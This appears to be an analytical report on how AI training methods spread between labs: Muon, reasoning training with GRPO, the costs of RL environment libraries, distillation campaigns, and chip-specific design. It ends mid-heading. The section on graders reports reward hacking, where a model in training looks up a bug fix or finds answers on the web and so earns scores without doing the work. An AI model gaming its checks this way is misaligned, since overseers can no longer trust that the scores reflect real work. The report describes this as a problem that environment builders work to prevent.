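Muon's rule fits on a page, and anyone could have copied it in October 2024, but other labs lacked a reason to risk an expensive training run on it. One contest run took about three chip-hours. Training Moonlight took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times as much compute, and Moonshot still didn't see the attention problem until its next, larger tests.

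Other optimisers have failed in a similar way. SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, recovered from its instabilities in a model with 621 million weights, but the same flaw ruined the run in a model with 8 billion. Khona and colleagues traced the fault to outdated gradient statistics and published a fix, so other labs do not have to find it themselves.

If Moonshot had kept its additions secret, the delay would have been longer, though it is hard to say by how much. Weight decay was already standard in AdamW, and DeepSeek controlled its attention scores differently, so a capable lab could probably have found its own fixes after some failed runs. Outsiders might not even have known that Moonshot was using Muon, although releasing the weights could have revealed it. Liu and colleagues found that over 90% of Moonlight's weight matrices had more even singular values than those of a matching model trained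 with AdamW.

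## Reasoning models: a withheld training method rebuilt within months

A reasoning model writes out its working at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics, and published its own method. The inventors of MLA and Muon published their methods, so o1 is a better test of how long secrecy lasts.

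Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of early reasoning models at around 10 on science and mathematics benchmarks, with a plausible range of 1 to 100. On those benchmarks, the gain may exceed that from the transformer. Results from Anthropic's models suggest that the new training and the longer answers contributed about equally.

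### From o1 to R1

On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt and GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed the improvement to "large-scale reinforcement learning" on the chain of thought. It included some sample chains and two charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think, but not the algorithm or the training data. Users saw only a summary of each chain, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep its "competitive advantage".

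Other developers soon released reasoning models of their own:

| Developer | Model | Release | Months after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |
| Nvidia | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | 7 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | 7 |

These five do not all count as independent rebuilds of o1, because Alibaba's early model solved only 50% of the AIME problems, and Nvidia and Microsoft trained their models partly on the outputs of R1 and of OpenAI's o3-mini.

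Release dates also overstate how long the method took to work out. DeepSeek used an early version of R1 to help train DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, so DeepSeek had a working reasoning model within about three months of o1's announcement. Epoch AI's newsletter reports a word-of-mouth rumour, which its writer finds believable, that Anthropic rebuilt the method in about two weeks. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months between o1's announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on training and preparing a product.

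### How the training works

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The core is an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. Take a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as a sum or a coding exercise with tests.
2. Let the model write several answers, each with its own chain of thought. DeepSeek used 16.
3. Score each answer, for example 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
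4. Work out how far each score is above or below the group's average.
5. Adjust the weights so that the above-average answers become more likely and the others less likely.

The fourth step uses this formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are. Aᵢ, called the advantage, determines whether the fifth step pushes the model toward or away from answer i, and how strongly.

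If the model writes four answers and two are right, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If only one answer were right, it would get about 1.73 and the three wrong ones about −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success on a hard problem more strongly.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The standard deviation is also zero, so *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards these groups of answers. A lab therefore needs problems that its current model solves some of the time.

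PPO, the usual algorithm before GRPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing. DeepSeek later found that PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics benchmark after careful tuning, so GRPO was convenient but probably not essential. OpenAI may well have used a different algorithm.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any worked solutions. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, so DeepSeek added stages of training on readable examples for R1.

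### A formula that was public before o1

DeepSeek had published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It had a modest effect then. The two experiments used the same advantage formula but differed in almost everything else:

| | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | R1-Zero, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 7 billion weights | 671 billion weights |
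| Answers per problem | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Source of the scores | A trained reward model | Fixed rules |
| Result | From 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark | From 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 |

DeepSeek changed all of this together, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. Its other trials offer some clues. Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek tried the training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. As these models' answers grew longer, they became repetitive. DeepSeek also avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model in a long training run tends to find answers that these reward models score higher than they should.

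So the formula was the easy part. Before o1, a lab that knew about GRPO had little reason to try it on its largest model with answers 30 times as long. Muon had the same problem at first. GRPO became popular after R1, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026) still used the same advantage formula. Like several other recent projects, it left out the penalty in DeepSeek's version for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

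### What crossed between the labs

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched Roger Bannister after he ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954. A lab that knows a result is possible can put far more people and chips into reaching it, and has less reason to give up after a few failures. OpenAI's charts were especially useful because they showed that performance kept improving with more computing.

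The announcement also gave rivals clues about the method. According to *o1 a technical primer*, outsiders could reconstruct quite a lot from the announcement's wording, which mentions both reinforcement learning and the chain of thought in a single sentence. The product provided another clue, because OpenAI could hide the chains of thought but not the long wait before an answer. This is an example of what RAND calls observability.

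Much of the rest was already public. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on o1's launch day, described the model as an extension of the 2022 prompting trick of asking a model to think step by step. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* adds that Anthropic's models were producing some hidden reasoning before o1.

Details leaked through gossip or job changes may also have helped, but Epoch AI gives no example of either for reasoning models.

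DeepSeek may also have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say DeepSeek did not add such text on purpose. That text is unlikely to have included o1's reasoning, because the training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek also tested its training method on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was announced. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This shows that the training can work without examples from o1, although 22.3% is far below o1's score.

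Most likely, DeepSeek was already close and went further and faster because of o1. Nobody knows how much later R1 would have appeared if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

### What the rebuild cost

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This tenfold gap mainly reflects the difference between the two base models. The estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added little, and most of R1's total is the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. The gap is therefore almost no evidence of whether copying the reasoning training method took less compute than inventing it.

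Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that that stage alone took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, a fifth of the pretraining compute, and cost roughly $1 million. DeepSeek gives a lower figure of $294,000 for the reasoning training and the examples used in it. Neither cost figure includes the base model or the failed experiments, and OpenAI has not disclosed a comparable figure for o1.

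The failures matter because rivals could not learn from OpenAI's announcement what to avoid. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It also tried tree search, which explores many partial answers, as AlphaGo did with moves in Go. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search tended to get stuck. DeepSeek published both failures but cautioned that other labs might still make these approaches work. A longer version of its paper added training settings and data details. The Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* quotes a reviewer of the version in *Nature* as saying that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". Labs that followed R1 thus had much more to work from than DeepSeek had from o1.

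### The AlphaFold 2 precedent

An earlier case from biology took about as long. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, won the CASP14 prediction contest in late 2020. About seven months later, on July 15, 2021, a small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind published its full method the same day.

The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences and predicted the final structure in a single network. They did not know the detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. On the CASP14 proteins, their model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% for how closely the predicted shapes matched the real ones. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, so missing details may not explain the whole gap.

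In both cases, a capable team used a public demonstration and a rough outline to reproduce most of the original system's performance. RoseTTAFold's remaining gap with AlphaFold 2 suggests that the unpublished details still had some value after seven months. R1 matched o1 more closely, but DeepSeek had far more computing power than an academic group and had already been working on a similar method.

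### Does secrecy buy only months?

OpenAI appears to have protected its advance for longer than the few months between its announcement of o1 and the release of R1. It had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so it could develop the method for at least eight months without rivals knowing that it worked. The announcement revealed that the method worked, which was the most useful fact, and only the recipe stayed secret. A lab that used such a model only for its own research could have kept its lead for longer, unless others found the method independently. DeepSeek's paper of February 2024 shows that this was a real possibility.

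These cases are also a biased sample. We know about o1 and AlphaFold 2 because their developers showed them publicly and others then came close to matching them. Any method that a lab has kept entirely secret for three years would be missing from any list of cases.

By the time DeepSeek caught up with o1 by releasing R1, OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3, which used ten times as much computing for reasoning training as o1. Epoch AI puts the gap between o1 and o3 at only four months.

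Timing also favoured followers, because reasoning training was so new that small sums bought large improvements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* contrasts R1's $1 million with the tens of millions that leading labs often spent on pretraining one model. A follower could easily afford the first version of the method, but not necessarily later ones.

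Even the first version, R1-Zero, required serious engineering, which is harder to copy than a formula. DeepSeek trained it on 512 chips for about 198 hours. The software had to generate thousands of long answers, check them and update the model, without leaving the chips idle during slow checks.

R1 was also weaker where checking answers took longer. On Aider, a test of code editing, it scored 53.3% against o1's 61.7%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to test. It expected better results from more training of that kind, which would require more tasks and faster ways to grade them. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines.

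## Libraries of RL environments, and copying their results by distillation

DeepSeek needed more tasks to train R1 further on software engineering. Training on a mathematics problem requires only a known answer, but training a model to repair programs or fill in spreadsheets requires RL environments, which are working copies of the software with graded tasks. A library of these is expensive to build but cheap to copy. Rivals without the library can also get part of its benefit by distilling a model trained on it.

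### Inside one coding task

A company can turn a past bug fix in an open-source project into a training task. It rolls the project's code repository back to just before the fix and packs it into a container with the other software the project needs, so that thousands of identical copies can run at once. The model gets a prompt with a description of the bug and a request to fix it, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.

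The grader is usually a set of tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others already pass and should still pass afterward, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. The model's fix doesn't have to match the programmer's.

The company also has to check the tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project automated this. Its software ran the tests on the old code, applied the programmer's own fix and ran them again. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and no other test broke. After this and some simpler filters, 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) yielded 21,336 usable tasks, or about 5%.

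Environments for office work take more work to build than coding environments because a copy of a program, such as a spreadsheet, has to behave like the original. But one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region, while a coding environment more often supports just one.

### Why a good grader is hard to write

RL strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a model can get the score without doing the work, training teaches it to cheat, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In the bug-fixing task, the repository may still contain its later history, including the programmer's fix, which the model can look up. The company can delete that history, but the model may then find the answer on the web. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment start-ups and AI labs for an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026. The interviewees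 consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

A grader can also be too crude. Several repairs may pass the same tests even though one is much better engineered. Slide presentations have no obvious test, so vendors hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria that another model can use to score the slides.

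Tasks must also have the right difficulty, because with methods such as GRPO a model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Several interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A pass rate of zero may mean the task is impossible. A company can rule this out by having a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer.

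A task's value depends on the model being trained, as *Envs-FORGE* (2026) also argues, so a library becomes less useful to its owner as the owner's models improve. The same tasks may be the right difficulty for training at a lab whose models are a year behind.

### The price of 10,000 tasks

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The environment may cost extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000, according to one interviewee. Two founders said that labs pay four to five times as much if the vendor agrees not to sell the same work to anyone else.

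Training on a task may cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the computing at $2,400 per task. They assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, that the model would make 64 attempts, and that the computing was worth what xAI charged its customers for Grok 4, or $15 per million tokens:

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

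Labs reuse a task in several training runs, and five runs bring the computing cost to $2,400 per task. One argument is that paying only $100 for a task is therefore a false economy, because a poor task also wastes the computing. Those who make this argument predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, so they have an interest in high prices. Some of their assumptions also push the figure up. They say the group size of 64 comes from R1, but DeepSeek used 16, which would cut $2,400 to $600. The price of Grok 4 probably includes a profit margin, although it is a fair measure of the cost to a lab that could have sold the computing instead. Their argument that bad tasks waste computing still holds at $600. The prices that Barber and Denain heard about five months later were mostly below the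 forecast.

These figures give a rough cost for a library of 10,000 tasks. That is a realistic size for one field, since DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, according to Kourabi and Patel. The table is for office tasks, on the assumption that 200 tasks share each copy of a program. A coding library would avoid most of the cost in the second row.

| Cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
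|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| 50 software copies at $20,000 to $300,000 | $1 million | $15 million |
| Computing at $600 to $2,400 per task | $6 million | $24 million |
| Total | $9 million | $59 million |

If the quoted prices are for non-exclusive sales, exclusive rights would raise the total to between $18 million and $199 million. The highest figure is about 1% of the $19 billion that forecasters expected OpenAI to spend on research computing in 2026, so a leading lab could easily afford one library of this size. But Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. A small lab cannot afford that.

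Labs need so many tasks because a skill learned in one environment carries over only partly to others. Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*) that some transfer happens but has "fundamental limitations". He also said that labs' models were diverging as each lab chose its own fields to train in. A follower that wants to fully match a rival has to cover every field the rival chose.

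### What money does not buy quickly

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. A researcher at a newer lab worried about contractors using language models to do their work. Another complained that the market is full of buggy copies of websites, hastily built with AI, that are useless for training. Given these problems, a newcomer with $59 million could easily end up with a bad library.

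Some ingredients of RL environments are also hard to buy. Google owns Docs and Sheets and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can turn its users' work into training tasks. Private code is also valuable for making these tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups to get their repositories.

### Selling and stealing the files

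A library's finished files are easy to copy, however much effort went into building them. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a larger successor to SWE-rebench, contains 32,079 coding tasks in about 29 terabytes of containers. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download all of it in under three days.

Vendors have good reason to sell the same files repeatedly, because a second sale costs them almost nothing and the files lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a newsletter investigation from November 2026, found at least nine American companies that sell training data to Chinese labs. Those labs reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, because a product that worked for a leading lab is probably good. ChinaTalk argues that this saves the Chinese labs computing. It does save what they would have wasted on bad environments, but they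 still have to run the training itself.

An exclusive contract protects an environment's files better than it protects what the vendor learned by making them. A vendor that cannot resell its replica of PowerPoint can build a similar one for another client and avoid its earlier mistakes. Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge's environments did a lot to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, but they did not measure the effect.

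Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of a Forbes investigation, reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. It adds that this trade faces few of the legal barriers that apply to advanced chips. The $500 million includes other kinds of data, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), and the sources give no separate figure for environments. The vendor Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

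Stealing training material could cost even less. On March 30, 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, which hires experts to write such material. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a copy, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors each day. It is unclear how much of the stolen data was training material and how much was personal files and interview videos, so the breach does not prove that a library of RL environments leaked. Meta took the risk seriously enough to pause its contracts with Mercor within days.

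### Free environments

Developers can get some environments without stealing or buying them. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish or download environments, and it pays people to add new ones. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect explains that developers can use the same environment to test a model, train it with RL or produce examples for distillation. The company wants people to share and improve environments the way programmers share code.

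Developers also mix open tasks with private ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an initial pool that combined the developer's own coding tasks, tasks from vendors and seven open collections. The developer discarded any task that failed its checks, so open tasks still required some work. Open collections help followers more than leaders, because a lab gains no lead from tasks that every rival can download.

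### Environments built by AI

AI has made coding environments far cheaper to produce. In a typical pipeline, software collects pull requests from GitHub, and a model works out how to install each project and run its tests. Most attempts used to fail at installation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that raised the success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

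Other developers' totals vary widely. Zhipu AI built more than 10,000 environments for *GLM-5*. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks, some based on real bugs and some on bugs that the pipeline inserted. *SWE-Universe* (2026) started with 33.3 million pull requests and turned more than 700,000 of them, about 2%, into environments. SWE-rebench V2 started with 29.5 million and kept 0.1%. Part of that twentyfold difference arose because SWE-rebench V2 dropped many projects to save on set-up costs, so the difference is weak evidence about which collection is better. The number of environments is therefore a poor guide to a library's value.

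The costs are far below vendors' prices. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports a cost of about $1 for an environment in which a model practises using software tools. The pipeline in *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) made imitation apps for 1,118 tasks for $302, or 27 cents per task. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a fuller accounting, with costs ranging from $2.90 per environment to $11.80 for software engineering, the most expensive of four fields. At that rate, 10,000 coding environments would cost $118,000, while vendors would charge $2 million to $20 million for 10,000 tasks.

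That study also found that adding environments gave a better return than its other ways of spending on training, and that this would hold until an environment cost about $40. By this measure, even a $200 task from a vendor would have to be much better than a generated one to justify its price.

Generated environments may well be lower in quality than those made by experts. About 17% of the *GUI-GENESIS* environments failed the pipeline's own check, and the researchers kept them anyway to compare the results with training on the real apps. Passing an automatic check is also weaker evidence of quality than an expert's approval. Erdil and colleagues expected leading labs to move away from generated tasks for this reason. *Agent World Model* (2026) argues instead that human-made environments are too few and too alike. Its pipeline generated 1,000 environments, each with its own database and tools,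 and the researchers used them for large-scale RL.

Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. Coding environments are unusually easy to build automatically, because a pull request often comes with a description of the problem, a working answer and tests, and GitHub holds millions of them. Tax returns and medical decisions leave no such public record. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that human experts still wrote most rubrics and that labs preferred human-made data. Models have improved a lot since then. By November, ChinaTalk was suggesting that a developer who waits long enough might as well ask GPT-6 Astra to build a slide-making environment. If that is right, the newest expert tasks are the hardest part of a library to rebuild, and even those do not stay scarce for long.

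### Copying what the library taught

Distillation lets a rival gain some of the benefits of a library of RL environments without having one. The rival sends a stronger model many tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Those answers contain some of what the stronger model learned in its environments, although the rival never sees the environments or their graders. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model, or teacher, gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually get only the finished text, and most people now call training on that text distillation too.

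DeepSeek tested this with R1 as the teacher. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI collected the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
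| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The method takes little money or compute. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. Training the 32-billion-weight model on them once takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, several hundred times less than the estimate for R1's own reasoning training. The method also works better than RL alone on a small model. The 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone reached only 22.3% on AIME.

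Smaller models lose some abilities more than others, however. The smallest one kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 32-billion-weight model came close to R1, but it uses almost as many weights for each token as R1 does, so it saves memory more than computation. An Epoch AI writer would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

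The amount of computing that distillation saves across many skills is harder to estimate. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the saving is several-fold, probably less than tenfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving in that case. Another piece of evidence is GPT-5 mini, which probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

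### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusations in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. MiniMax held more than 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

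Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion tokens.

In some of the exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, so Claude acted as a grader for DeepSeek's own RL. According to Anthropic, labs also use distillation campaigns to generate tens of thousands of RL tasks. A strong model can therefore help a rival rebuild the library of RL environments as well as imitate its results.

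Anthropic competes with these labs and supports limits on chip sales to China. It says it identified the labs from IP addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but its announcement does not include the underlying records.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI made wider accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also accused Zhipu AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

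The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7, released a month later, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released after mid-2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the entries, but the agencies don't mention the updates. Their list is therefore poor evidence that the original R1 depended on American models.

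China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls the accusations groundless, describes distillation as a neutral and commonly used technique, and says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also complained that Washington was using its security agencies to interfere in ordinary business. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In July, a White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Gokce's *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026) reports that the foreign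 ministry responded then by saying China's progress came from its own strength in science and technology.

Most of the ministry's statement defends distillation as legitimate, and Chinese researchers almost certainly use American models this way. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters investigation from November 2026 that draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case from November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of its answers. They translated these with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen2.5 model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work.

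Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to China's best models. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers instead called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. The Chinese labs could settle the question by training the same model with and without the American outputs, but they have little reason to publish the result.

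### What distillation cannot supply

A rival can distil only a model that it can use, so a lab can prevent others from copying its best model by keeping it for itself or for selected customers. For models on public sale, the US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and providers can also secretly switch these users to a weaker model. These measures will probably slow distillation rather than stop it. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests. As soon as Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

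Distillation also seems to be a poor substitute for RL. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning well in many different environments usually requires large-scale RL. The evidence from recent models is mixed. ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4 made its main gains in RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more in the earlier stage of training on examples, when distillation happens. Xiaomi's result may mean only that it had better examples to imitate.

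A follower therefore has reason to do both, first using distillation to reach a decent level cheaply and then using RL to go further. Moonshot and Zhipu AI reportedly distill American models and buy environments from American vendors.

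## Hardware-software codesign: methods fitted to particular chips

Hardware-software codesign means designing a model and its software around particular chips and networks, or designing the chips around the model. Google, for example, designs its own chips alongside its models. Code written for a particular chip is easy to copy, but it may run slowly or not at all on a different chip. DeepSeek fitted V3 closely to an Nvidia chip with slow connections to other chips, and reportedly struggled when it tried to train a later model on Huawei's chips.

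### Why the same calculation runs at different speeds

An AI chip's advertised speed is the number of FLOP it could perform each second if its arithmetic units never had to wait. Most of that speed comes from units that only multiply matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and Huawei calls cube units. Slower general-purpose units do all other operations, so a model that needs many of them leaves much of the chip idle.

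The arithmetic units also have to wait for data from the chip's memory. An Nvidia H800 can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times, so memory need not slow it down. But adding two lists of 16-bit numbers moves six bytes per addition, which limits the chip to less than a thousandth of its peak speed. Engineers therefore combine several small steps into one kernel, a program that runs on the chip, so that intermediate results don't have to go to memory and back.

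A large model runs on many chips, and the links between them can matter more than the chips themselves. DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, work through an example in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, this takes:

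(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

DeepSeek's software alternates between two batches, so each of the 61 layers takes twice that long. This limits the model to at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With links of 900 gigabytes per second, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Real systems are slower because the calculation ignores delays and assumes communication is the only limit.

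The number format also matters, because halving the bits in each number halves the data to move and, if the chip has circuits for the smaller format, roughly doubles the arithmetic speed. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a port of the smaller V4 model to older AMD chips. The model stores its experts' weights in 4 bits, but these chips have no 4-bit arithmetic, so the software has to unpack the weights while the model runs. The small format still saves memory, but the unpacking adds work.

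A number format can be designed around one chip's circuits. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes a 4-bit format in which 64 numbers share one set of scales, because a unit in Huawei's Ascend chips multiplies 64 pairs of numbers at once. Nvidia's format uses groups of 16, so the same Huawei unit would have to handle four groups at once. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei's format needs about 10% less power, but it reports no measurements of power or speed.

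### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Zhao and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-V3 show how to work it out:

1. The cluster of 2,048 H800 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,542 tokens per chip per second.
2. Training on one token takes about 250 billion FLOP, so each chip performed 1,542 × 250 billion = 385 trillion useful FLOP per second.
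3. The H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion FLOP per second, so utilisation was 385 / 989 = 39%.

The utilisation figure depends on how a lab counts. Zhao and colleagues also give a figure of 44%, which includes attention calculations between each token and later ones, though the model does not use them. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high. Utilisation would be only about 19% when measured against that peak.

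### Fitting DeepSeek-V3 to the H800

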